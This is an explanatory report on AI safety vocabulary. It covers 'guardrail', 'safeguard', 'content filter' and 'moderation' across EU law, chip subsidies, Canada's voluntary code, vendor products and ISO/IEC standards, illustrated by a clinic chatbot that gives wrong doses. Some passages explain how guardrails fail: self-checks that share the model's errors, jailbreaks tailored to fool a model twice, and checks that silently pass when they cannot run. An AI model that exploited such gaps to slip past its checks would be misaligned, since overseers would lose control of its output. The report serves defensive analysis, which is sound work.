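Part of this confusion exists because two professions developed separately. The Columbia Convening brought together more than 45 AI experts in San Francisco in November 2024. Its proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe "disconnects" between trust and safety, the field that looks after online platforms, and responsible AI, which works on the models. The proceedings attribute these to differences in terminology and in frameworks for harm, and to organisational, educational and cultural silos.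 As a result, the two fields are slow to share tools and lessons.

Trust-and-safety staff typically protect users from harmful people, behaviour and content. Frameworks for AI risk add protecting users from the AI system and protecting the system from malicious users. Someone who has spent ten years removing harassment from a social network may therefore understand "content safety" more narrowly than an AI developer does. This is the judgement of practitioners, but product pages support it. The proceedings cite a page by the French developer Mistral that is titled "Moderation" but has a web address ending in "guardrailing".

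The convening used "content safety filter" as the general term, above safeguards and guardrails, which follows the platform tradition of controlling content. This choice affects what readers would expect a list of "filters" to contain. For example, Microsoft's current documentation classes limits on which tools an agent may use as guardrails, but it would be odd to call them content filters.

The proceedings also explain why the gap matters for responsibility. Most closed models sold through an online interface come with some built-in filtering, but a firm that builds on an open model has to choose and install its own, often from tools that don't work well together. Existing law on user-generated content, such as the rules on child sexual abuse material, can also require a firm to control an AI system's inputs and outputs. Trust-and-safety staff would probably know those rules, but a machine-learning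 team might not.

### Whether a blocked answer brings reasons or an appeal

When a platform in the EU removes a user's post, the user is entitled to reasons and can complain. The wording of the Digital Services Act appears to give neither right to a user whose chatbot declines to answer, because a chatbot's answers come from the provider's own model and so aren't information "provided by recipients of the service".

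Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is also disputed. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because it stores users' prompts and the GPTs they build. They also classify search engines as hosting services, though the Act does not expressly do so and scholars disagree. If they are right, OpenAI must give reasons when it restricts what users have supplied, but their argument would not make the model's answers the user's content.

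A rejected prompt is a harder case, because the user wrote it. Article 17 also covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", and a lawyer could argue that a classifier suspends the service for one request when it rejects a prompt for breaking the usage policy. But the user still has the service and can rephrase the question at once. The complaints procedure is even less likely to apply, because it covers online platforms, which spread information to the public, and a private chat isn't public.

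| What OpenAI restricts | Who supplied it | Statement of reasons | Complaints procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT in the public store | User | Very likely | Very likely |
| An account, because of prompts or uploads | User | Yes, if ChatGPT is a hosting service | Doubtful for private chats, though OpenAI offers an appeal |
| A single prompt | User | Arguable | Doubtful |
| The model's answer | OpenAI's model | Apparently not | Apparently not |

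OpenAI's reporting fits this reading. Its 2024 report lists terminated accounts, disabled links to shared conversations, blocked search results, restricted GPTs and deleted forum posts as moderation, but does not include refused answers. The list on OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, is similar. According to that page, the company "may notify" users of its reasons for an enforcement action, and users can appeal by email.

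OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface among the services covered and notes that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It also says that OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. A warning is therefore recorded as a restriction even if the account still works, while the listed actions don't include a category for answers that users never received. A company's reports don't determine what the law requires, and OpenAI has an interest in a narrow definition.

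Researchers often use "content moderation" in its wider sense. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats a model's refusals as content moderation and sorts them by stated reason: text length, content policy, misinformation or legal risk. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), on chatbots and elections, is more cautious, calling the extension of content moderation to chatbots "not self-evident". It adds that the EU's AI Act does not address content moderation. Article 86 of the Act does provide a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which would rarely include an ordinary refusal to answer a question.

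Users often see an apparent reason for a refusal. A model may write that a request breaks its content policy, but this is generated text and need not reflect what caused the refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring* found one pattern of refusals inconsistent. It also found that GPT-5 cited legal risk far more often than GPT-4 had, although the material came from Wikipedia. A runtime classifier leaves a better record. Microsoft's and Google's services report to the customer's software that a filter acted and which category of harm it found. In the clinic's case, though, the software firm would receive that message, and the parent would see only what the firm chose to display.

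When ChatGPT gives an answer that should have been blocked, EU users can report it through an OpenAI form. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of this form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted twenty reports of harmful content from ChatGPT. Nineteen got no response. Twenty reports from one account are a small sample, but they were sent through the form that OpenAI tells EU users to use.

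The EU has since tightened its supervision of ChatGPT, though mainly through duties that apply to the service as a whole. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights.

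ChatGPT's designation under the DSA is based on its 159.1 million EU search users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people know ChatGPT mainly as a chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. Regulators and outside researchers could then examine whether ChatGPT refuses too much or too little, but an individual user would still have no decision to appeal.

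"Moderation" therefore has two readings that would assign different duties. If a refusal counts as moderation of the user's information, OpenAI may have to explain it; otherwise, the company does not. No known case has yet depended on which reading is correct, and the Commission has barely begun supervising under the new duties.

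## Guardrail: from policy metaphor to software product

Policy writers and software engineers both took "guardrail" from the barrier beside a road. In policy, the word usually means a rule that an organisation has to follow, while in software it usually means a program that checks a model's inputs or outputs. A company can therefore break a policy guardrail while all its software guardrails are working.

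### Conditions on chip subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offers companies money to make semiconductors in the United States. Congress attached conditions so that recipients would not use the money to build up the chip industries of rivals such as China. The U.S. Department of Commerce calls these conditions "national security guardrails" in its press release for the final rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails*. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not materially expand chip production in a "foreign country of concern". Recipients also may not engage in certain joint research or technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern". If a recipient breaks these conditions, the department can take back the entire award.

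NIST published the rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*, on September 25, 2023. Its introduction uses "guardrails" as a collective name for provisions that include the Expansion Clawback and the Technology Clawback. The duties depend on narrower terms such as "material expansion," which means an increase in capacity of more than five percent for plants that make advanced chips and more than ten percent for plants that make older ones.

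NIST received 27 submissions on its draft. Some commenters pointed out that the definition of "existing facility" mixed what a plant was designed to produce with what it was producing when the company signed its funding agreement. The two figures can differ widely, since factories often run below capacity. NIST agreed that the wording needed work and decided that each funding agreement would address the plant's baseline capacity.

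In that episode, the answer to all three questions about whether a word mattered is close to yes, but the word was "capacity", not "guardrail". People read "capacity" in two ways, the readings could have permitted different amounts of expansion, and the agency changed its text. How anyone understood "guardrail" made little difference, because a company had to read the clawback provisions to learn its duties.

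### Canada's voluntary code

The Government of Canada's discussion paper *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (August 16, 2023) proposed a voluntary code for companies that develop or run systems such as ChatGPT. Outside the title, the word appears only in a remark about the "urgent need and broad support for guardrails". The proposed duties apply to whole organisations and include staff training, audits and human oversight as well as technical tests.

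One of the paper's measures would have covered the clinic's chatbot. Developers, deployers and operators were all to identify harmful inappropriate uses and take steps against them, for instance by making the system's limits clear. The paper gives the example of a language model that people use for medical or legal advice.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published the finished code on September 27 under a new title, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023). The text no longer uses the word "guardrail" and gives "safeguards against malicious use" as an example of a measure that reduces risk. Officials kept using the word. In the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), the minister promises that leading companies will adopt "responsible guardrails". The Government of Canada's *Question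 Period Note*, a briefing from November 2024, still gives the "urgent need for guardrails" as the reason for the code.

Some of the substance changed too. The code divides duties between developers and "managers", who put a system into operation, control its parameters or access, or monitor it. The software firm and the clinic could both be managers. The discussion paper had suggested internal and independent audits before and after launch. The code mentions third-party audits before release, and the OECD's summary, *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026), lists these among the extra measures for systems open to the public. The consultation, which had 92 respondents according to the summary, is a more likely source of these changes than the loss of one word from the title.

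The government meant the code as a bridge to a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. According to the law firm MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, that bill died when the parliamentary session closed ahead of the 2025 election. The code stayed in place, and its signatories rose from 14 in early November 2023 to 46 by March 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*, March 2025). Ignoring the code breaks a public promise, while a chip maker that ignores the CHIPS guardrails may have to repay its subsidy. Australia's government later used the word "guardrail" for AI practices of its own.

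### Four products

NVIDIA, the chip company, released NeMo Guardrails as open-source software on April 25, 2023, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). Cohen, in *Right on Track*, the company's launch post, described three kinds of guardrail:

- Topical guardrails keep a chatbot on its subject, so that a customer-service assistant doesn't discuss the weather.
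- Safety guardrails filter unwanted language and make the chatbot refer only to credible sources.
- Security guardrails limit its connections to outside applications known to be safe.

The word thus covered keeping a chatbot on company business as well as preventing harm.

On its technical blog, NVIDIA defined guardrails as programmable rules that "sit in between a user and an LLM", and compared them to the guardrails on a highway. In October 2023, its own researchers used the word more broadly than the blog did, to include trained refusals. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "embedded" rails, which a developer trains into the model, from "programmable" rails, which a customer adds while the model is in use.

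NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the model. It first uses a language model to reduce the user's message to a short standard phrase, such as "ask about politics", and compares this phrase with dialogue rules that the customer has written. If a rule matches, it determines the next step, such as telling the user that the chatbot cannot answer. If no rule matches, the language model chooses the next step and writes a reply to fit it.

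Customers can add checks on the user's message and the chatbot's answer, and many of these also work by asking a language model a question. To check a fact, the software gives the model a source text and the chatbot's answer, and asks whether the text supports the answer.

Rebedea and colleagues tested these checks. With gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the system blocked about 93% of harmful requests without the checks and close to 99% with checks on both input and output. It also blocked 2% of helpful requests. The fact check was right about 80% of the time, which is far too unreliable for a clinic to use for checking doses. The team advised customers not to rely on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

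Guardrails AI, founded in 2023, uses the word for a software product. *Ensuring LLM Safety for Production Applications with Shreya Rajpal* (2023), a TWIML AI podcast page dated September 18, describes the company's software as a catalogue of validators that run on top of language models. On February 15, 2024, the company opened a hub where developers can share validators, which it announced in *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024). Its packages on PyPI, the main index of Python software, include one that looks for bias about age, sex or religion and another that checks whether the output is valid HTML. The company therefore uses "guardrail" for checks on bias and also for checks on badly formed HTML, which rarely hurts anybody.

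Amazon's cloud division, AWS, previewed its guardrails product on November 28, 2023, in *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023), and made it generally available on April 23, 2024, with *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024). In both announcements, AWS says guardrails let customers "implement safeguards", defining one of this report's four words with another, and distinguishes guardrails from the protections that model makers build into their models.

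OpenAI's current documentation for people who build AI agents, *Guardrails and human review*, defines guardrails as automatic checks on input, output or tool use. Its sample guardrail stops a customer-support agent from doing maths homework. Human review, which pauses the agent until someone approves an action, is a separate control. Under this definition, the nurse who approves each reply at the clinic would not be a guardrail, although human oversight was central to Canada's "guardrails" paper.

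The documentation also warns that some guardrails cover only part of a system. When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that gives the final answer. A buyer who hears that a product "has guardrails" might not realize that an agent in the middle can run without either kind.

OpenAI also offers a separate Guardrails package, still in preview, whose built-in guardrails include moderation and the detection of personal data and off-topic prompts. Mozilla.ai lists OpenAI's moderation classifier in its catalogue of guardrails as *OpenAI Moderation*. Developers can thus buy or download the successor to OpenAI's "content filter" as a guardrail.

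In an older copy of the package's documentation, OpenAI describes what happens if a check cannot run, for example because someone mistyped a model's name. By default, the system carries on and reports that the check was not triggered. OpenAI called this "fail-safe mode". Machine designers generally use "fail-safe" to mean the opposite. A press with a fail-safe light beam, for example, stops if the beam loses power. To get an error when a check broke, customers had to switch on a setting called "fail-secure".

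If the clinic's log recorded only whether the guardrail was triggered, an investigator could mistake a check that never ran for one that examined the dose and found nothing wrong. OpenAI currently gives developers of cybersecurity agents stricter advice, which is to "fail closed" when a review times out.

### What researchers count as a guardrail

Academic surveys multiplied in 2024, and each had to decide what counted as a guardrail. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) places guardrails at the last stage of a model's lifecycle, when users talk to it. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) define a guardrail mathematically, as something separate from the model. Other researchers define the boundary differently.

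| Work | What counts as a guardrail |
|---|---|
| Rebedea and colleagues | Training inside the model, and prompts, dialogue rules or checks around it |
| *Safeguarding Large Language Models* | Measures that oversee users' interaction with a deployed model |
| Shi and colleagues | Mainly instructions in the system prompt |
| Chen and colleagues | Modules that check the input before the model and the output after it |
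| Kuamr and colleagues | A filter that passes, changes or blocks the model's answer |

If the clinic's staff had deleted the line "never state a dose" from the system prompt, they would have removed a guardrail as Shi and colleagues' survey uses the word, but not as Chen and colleagues' survey uses it.

Kumar and colleagues write the model's answer as *y* and the guardrail as a function *G*, so the user receives *y′* = *G*(*y*). They judge *G* mainly by two probabilities. Residual risk is the chance that the guardrail accepts an answer, given that the answer is harmful. The false positive rate is the chance that it rejects an answer, given that the answer is safe. Their "no free lunch" hypothesis is that any attempt to reduce residual risk makes answers less useful, raises the false positive rate or slows the system down.

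The definition covers three kinds of tool. The first is services from large providers, and the team gives OpenAI's moderation interface, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails as examples. Each name contains a different word that the industry favours ("moderation", "safety" and "guardrails"). The second is small classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model. The third is large language models instructed to judge an answer. According to the studies that Kumar and colleagues review, these large-model judges typically take five to ten times as long as classifiers.

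A system prompt doesn't fit this mathematics well because it changes what the model writes, so there may be no rejected answer to count. An experimenter can still compare the model with and without the prompt, but the result differs from a filter's residual risk. Two vendors could therefore both report that their guardrails "stop 95% of harmful output" after measuring different things.

Researchers also disagree about whether a guardrail should check that an answer is true. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a February 2024 paper, leaves accuracy out because it is "arguably not the responsibilities of the guardrails". NVIDIA's toolkit includes a fact check, and OpenAI's package includes a check for hallucinations, statements a model has made up. A wrong dose is mainly an inaccurate answer, so the software firm could cite the paper to argue that no guardrail had failed, while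 the clinic could cite the product pages to argue that one had.

An engineer who searches only for "guardrails" might also miss earlier work and conclude that the subject began in 2023. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) traces guardrails to research, including work on dialogue systems, that may not have used the term.

### The York critique

*AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, a white paper from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, argues that the guardrail metaphor misleads people about how to control the risks of AI. The university's announcement, *New white paper* (December 20, 2024), suggests that the idea of guardrails may be "over-simplistic" and proposes drawing on safety engineering for more specific strategies, especially for general-purpose AI.

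A highway engineer installing a guardrail knows where the drop is, how heavy the traffic will be and how strong the barrier must be to hold a lorry. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't know what people will ask it, and so can't list all the ways it might go wrong. A road barrier is also a single object that an inspector can visit, whereas an AI "guardrail" may be a behaviour the model learned in training, a sentence in a prompt or a separate program.

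The white paper divides controls into intrinsic ones, which belong to the model itself, such as trained refusals, and extrinsic ones, which act from outside it, such as a separate classifier or a nurse. Rebedea and colleagues similarly distinguish embedded rails from programmable ones. The system prompt is hard to classify under either scheme, because it comes from outside the model but works only if the model has learned to follow it.

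The York engineers also arrange controls in a hierarchy of five levels. The best-known hierarchy in workplace safety also has five: eliminate the hazard, substitute something less dangerous, isolate people from the hazard by engineering, change how people work, and give them protective equipment. The earlier measures are generally more reliable because they depend less on people behaving well. ISO uses similar reasoning to order its measures for machine designers.

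In the clinic's case, the workplace hierarchy would lead to questions that "does it have guardrails?" does not raise:

1. The clinic could eliminate the hazard by not letting the chatbot discuss doses at all.
2. It could substitute a fixed table of doses for text that a model generates.
3. The software firm could add a separate program that compares any number in an answer with that table.
4. A nurse could approve each reply.
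5. The parent could receive a warning to check the label, which is the weakest protection and leaves the last check to the person at risk.

Engineers and managers might call several of these measures guardrails, so a clinic that had only the warning could still say it had a guardrail.

The white paper's remaining objection is to a model guarding itself. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause defeats several protections at once. Suppose that a model wrongly answers 7% of harmful requests and that a second check misses 10% of harmful requests. If the two fail independently, only 0.7% get through. If the check misses every request that the model wrongly answers, 7% still get through.

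To detect invented facts, NeMo Guardrails sends a model the same question several times, then has the model check whether its answers agree. This catches contradictions, which are common when the model is uncertain. But if the model has firmly learned a wrong drug dose, it may give that dose every time and pass the check.

The experiments by Rebedea and colleagues suggest that self-checking still has some value. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the checks raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to 99%, stopping roughly six in seven of those that would otherwise have got through. In a test of twenty questions with no right answer, the same model declined or hedged on 65% alone and 95% with the consistency check. Twenty questions is a very small sample, and the harmful requests came from an existing collection. Somebody who writes a jailbreak for a particular model has a better chance of fooling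 that model twice, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works against such attacks, where common-mode failure matters most.

*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* calls for similar discipline but keeps the word "guardrail". It recommends the kind of process that standards require for safety-critical software in cars and aircraft, in which engineers write down the requirements, then design, test and verify against them. The paper identifies the requirements as the hardest part, and the York engineers think the metaphor helps least there.

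### Whether to keep the word

The York paper advises engineers to keep using "guardrail" with outsiders, who already know the word, and to use more exact terms among themselves. This compromise is sensible for a public lecture but works less well in procurement, where the outsider is the buyer and the conversation may end in a contract.

Staff at dxw, a British digital agency, had the same argument on Slack, and the agency's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) sets out both sides. Those against the word said it could lead clients to believe that the bad outcome "can't happen", when the guardrail might be only a polite instruction in a prompt. Those in favour replied that real guardrails are imperfect too, since people climb over balcony railings and motorway barriers corrode. The word is also in the dictionary and in general use, so a campaign against it would probably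 waste effort. Both sides agreed that the agency should be open about the risks whatever it called the controls.

The reply about balconies addresses the complaint that "guardrail" sounds too safe, but not the complaint that the word doesn't specify which component someone has installed. That vagueness makes a failure harder to trace than one on a motorway, where everyone can see which barrier gave way after an accident.

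Lawyers have a different worry, that guardrails miss many legal risks. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski describe guardrails as filters that catch obvious problems such as threats, hate speech or banned words. They argue that legal risk more often depends on context. A chatbot can give plausible but wrong medical advice, disclose confidential information or treat a protected group unfairly without using any word on a filter's list, and the company may still be liable.

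They therefore tell governance teams to ask not only whether guardrails are in place, but also which risks the guardrails leave uncovered, how consistently they work, what evidence supports them and what happens when they fail. Teams should also request documents on any other controls.

All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, so their case for more testing and monitoring suits their employer. Their argument also depends on a narrow definition. If guardrails include human approval and organisational rules, as they did in Canada's discussion paper, it is no longer obvious that they miss legal risk. But the argument holds up well for the runtime filters that most vendors sell as guardrails, and the questions are useful whichever definition a vendor uses. Asking which risks the clinic's guardrails left uncovered would have exposed the problem before any parent used the chatbot,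 because wrong doses were not on Microsoft's list.

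## What AI standards define and what they leave undefined

Committees write technical standards partly to settle what words mean, but for AI they have mostly defined words other than "guardrail". ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It defines "control" and builds its requirements on that term. Its introduction uses "safeguards" without defining it, and none of the four words appears in its requirements.

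### How a standard fixes a word

Most standards have a "Terms and definitions" clause that pairs each term with a short phrase readers can substitute for it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), or 22989 for short, is the dictionary for ISO and IEC's AI standards. It defines "AI component" as a "functional element that constructs an AI system" and cross-references a separate entry for "AI system".

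Committees often borrow definitions. The committee for 22989 took its entry for "automatic" from an older computing vocabulary, and recorded the source and its change of "a process or equipment" to "a process or system". Committees can also borrow a whole vocabulary. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) lists 22989 as a normative reference, a document whose content counts as part of the requirements. It adopts all of the terms in 22989 and adds some of its own.

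ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, and its rule for dated references is that "only the edition cited applies". If the committee amends 22989, the new definitions strictly don't apply in 42001 until someone updates the reference. A lawyer could argue that they apply immediately, because the clause that adopts the terms mentions 22989 without a date.

Only some statements in a standard bind the organisation that follows it. ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. A note in the main text may explain a requirement but not add one. Notes to a definition matter more, because they can change how a reader applies the term. In ISO/IEC 22989, a note to "knowledge" rules out any implication that an AI system understands something. A note to "artificial general intelligence" records that people often use the term "in a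 stronger sense" than the definition.

The boundary between binding and explanatory text can be unclear. India adopted 42001 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Its Annex B is labelled "normative", but nearly all the guidance there uses "should", and an organisation need not justify leaving any of it out. Conversely, a note to the definition of "statement of applicability", a document that lists an organisation's controls, uses "shall" twice. The same definition gives the wrong cross-reference number after "controls", which leads to the entry for information security, though this is unlikely to mislead an auditor.

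A standard's definitions also don't automatically apply outside it. If the clinic's contract with the software firm promises "guardrails" without mentioning a standard, no entry in 22989 determines what the firm owes.

### Where the four words appear

In the table, "absent" applies only to the part of the text named in the first column. "Unchecked" means the word may or may not appear in the text, and may or may not be defined there.

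| Text | Safeguard | Guardrail | Content filter | Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001: introduction, clauses 1–10, Annex A | Used without definition | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 22989: general AI terms | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 22989: terms on trustworthiness and later clauses | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Draft Amendment 1 to 22989: new definitions and text on alignment | Used without definition | Absent | Absent | Absent |
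| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| NIST AI 600-1, on generative AI | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition, on attacks | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| NIST's trustworthy-AI glossary | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| European committee JTC 21's own drafts | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

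The introduction to 42001 says that features such as continuous learning or a lack of transparency "can warrant different safeguards" from those an organisation would use if it did the same task without AI. "Safeguards" could mean almost any precaution here, but the vagueness does little harm because an introduction imposes no duties.

The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2025), could have more influence. It adds vocabulary for generative AI, with 17 new entries that include "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", but none of the four words. A new passage on AI alignment describes safety alignment as an effort "to implement safeguards within the AI system and its use". On this reading, trained refusals would be safeguards because they are within the system, and the nurse who approves each reply could be one too because she is part of its use. Ramnauth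 and colleagues, however, don't count trained refusals as safeguards. If the draft passes unchanged, the standard will explain alignment with a word whose meaning engineers dispute.

The draft's entry for "prompt" comes closest to describing one of the layers in the clinic's chatbot. It defines a prompt as input that gives "overarching instructions", and according to a note, a prompt can include "controls on the output". The software firm's instruction "never state a dose" would be such a control. The draft has no term for a program that checks whether the model obeyed.

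The committee could define "guardrail" without choosing between its meanings. The draft has two entries for "transformer", one for a type of neural network and another for a particular design built from it. The committee could likewise write one entry for guardrails that are rules for an organisation and another for guardrails that are software. It could also add a note warning readers about a second use, as the draft does for artificial general intelligence.

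One reason to leave the word undefined is that amending a standard can take years. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a project page from Germany's standards institute, work on the amendment began in May 2024. National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2025, and the European edition is listed for publication on March 17, 2027. By then vendors may have renamed their products again, as Microsoft did when it started calling its content filters guardrails. A definition of "large language model" should stay accurate longer than one based on a product category.

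Europe has imported most of this vocabulary through the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The committee adopted the text of 22989 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023) "without any modification", according to the notice in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). National bodies had until December 2023 to withdraw conflicting standards. Europe has also adopted 42001 as a standard, which has a Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Any gaps in the original definitions were imported too. JTC 21 is also writing its own standards to support the EU's AI Act, and those could define words that the imported ones don't.

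In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. AI 600-1 applies it to generative AI, and AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. Readers can't assume that "safeguards" in these documents has the information-security meaning NIST gave it in FIPS 200.

### What the standards use instead

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The committee took this definition from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, uses it too. In 42001, the committee also put the tag "risk" in front of the definition, which is useful because engineers have another standard meaning for the word. IEC's *control* (2013) defines it as "purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives", such as a thermostat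 regulating the temperature of a room.

The first sense is broader than most meanings of "safeguard". It covers "any process, policy, device, practice" that affects risk, so every layer of the clinic's chatbot could be a control, from the training data to the usage policy. A note adds that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. An ineffective control therefore still counts as a control, so an auditor has to ask separately whether it exists and whether it works.

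So the definition of "control" isn't what makes the term useful to an auditor. The useful part is the record that an organisation has to keep about each one. Bureau of Indian Standards' text of 42001 sets out the procedure, called risk treatment. For the chatbot, the software firm would have to work through these steps:

1. It chooses what to do about the risk of a dangerous dose, for example removing the source of the risk or making a wrong answer less likely.
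2. It decides which controls that choice requires.
3. It compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to see whether it has forgotten any.
4. It writes the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the firm included and left out.
5. It draws up a treatment plan, and the responsible managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

An auditor can ask for the result of each step, from the risk assessment to the managers' approval, without deciding what a guardrail is.

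Most of the standard's 38 reference controls require the organisation to document something or set up a process, such as a way for staff to report concerns. None is a content filter, a classifier or a refusal. A firm can add its own technical controls, and one that runs a chatbot would probably need to. The controls are deliberately general because the standard has to suit a bank that scores loans as well as a firm that sells chatbots. As a result, two certified companies may have entirely different protections.

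"Mitigation" is less helpful to an auditor. 42001 doesn't define the word, but gives "mitigation measures" as an example of treatment. If a company reports only that it "has mitigations", an auditor would have to check the treatment plan to learn whether they make harm less likely or less severe. Guide 51's general term, "risk reduction measure", comes with an order of priority, so an auditor can ask why a designer added a protective device before trying a safer design. 42001 doesn't rank its controls this way. Under Guide 51, the software firm would have to explain why it didn't replace generated doses with a fixed table. Under 42001, it could choose the nurse's approval from the start if it justified the choice and its managers accepted the remaining risk.

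The most useful control in Annex A for accountability may be one about suppliers and customers. It requires an organisation to ensure that responsibilities are "allocated between the organization, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties". If the software firm and the clinic had written down who checks doses, an investigator could work out who had failed without interpreting "guardrail".

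ISO/IEC 42001 groups AI developers and AI deployers together as "producers" and puts system integrators among the "partners". The AI company that trained a model and the clinic that put it to use could thus both be producers, while the software firm between them would be a partner. These groups overlap and an organisation can have several roles, so assigning a responsibility only to "the producer" would not settle which organisation holds it.

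### Company frameworks and international standards

Large AI companies describe many of their protections in their own documents, called frontier safety frameworks. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. It relies mainly on ISO 31000 and on ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because that standard covers a management system, of which risk management is only one component.

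The clearest terminology problem was the word "evaluation". In the standards, risk evaluation is the step where an organisation compares a risk it has analysed with limits it set earlier and decides what to do. In the company frameworks, a model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, which the standards would place one step earlier, under risk analysis. A reader who learns that a company "completed its evaluations" could conclude that someone had judged the risk acceptable, when the company had only measured a capability.

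Ziosi and colleagues had less trouble with "safeguard". The frameworks usually use "mitigations" or "safeguards" where the standards use "risk treatment", and the team could match the terms by looking at what the measures were for. But the frameworks include specific measures, such as fine-tuning, misuse filtering and staged release, that the team rarely found in AI risk standards. An auditor using ISO/IEC 23894 could recognise a misuse filter as risk treatment but would find little there about how good the filter should be.

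Some apparent differences in vocabulary were actually missing information. Standards require an organisation to set "risk criteria", and the frameworks have "capability thresholds" in roughly the same place. In aviation, the criterion for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The companies' thresholds are mostly qualitative, and many describe a scenario to avoid. The team often found no explicit link between a threshold and the likelihood or severity of harm. Renaming the thresholds "risk criteria" would not give an auditor that link.

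The standards also define risk differently from one another. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 42001 follows ISO 31000's approach, although a note lets organisations adopt a definition from their own sector. The companies tend to leave their definitions implicit. OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds over some baseline, and other frameworks seem to rely on the same idea.

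The team also found that companies use red-teaming, in which testers attack a model, both to discover new risks and to check whether protections hold. The statement "we red-teamed the model" could refer to either purpose, so an auditor would need to know which one the testers had.

The frameworks went further than the standards on several points. The standards rarely included testing by outsiders, and the general ones did not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents. The comparison is based on public documents from 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may record more internally. It includes no case of a company misreading a standard because of a word. The team singles out only one term, "evaluation", as easy to confuse. It mostly recommends that companies and standards bodies add content, such as reasons for a threshold or a plan for implementing a mitigation.

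*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the study's four headings is risk treatment. With a common set of criteria, assessors can compare a company that writes "safeguards" with one that writes "mitigations", as long as each describes what it does. According to the study, new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A vague commitment could therefore matter more than it did when the frameworks were only voluntary.

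### One requirement, two kinds of evidence

Clause 8.3 of 42001 requires an organisation to carry out its risk treatment plan and check that it works. Suppose the software firm behind the clinic's chatbot wants a certificate under the standard, and its plan contains the line "Dangerous dosing advice: safeguard in place". The auditor must check whether the safeguard exists and works. The evidence the auditor needs depends on whether "safeguard" means a company process, here the nurse's approval of each reply, or a runtime classifier that checks doses.

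| What the auditor asks | If the safeguard is a process | If it is a runtime classifier |
|---|---|---|
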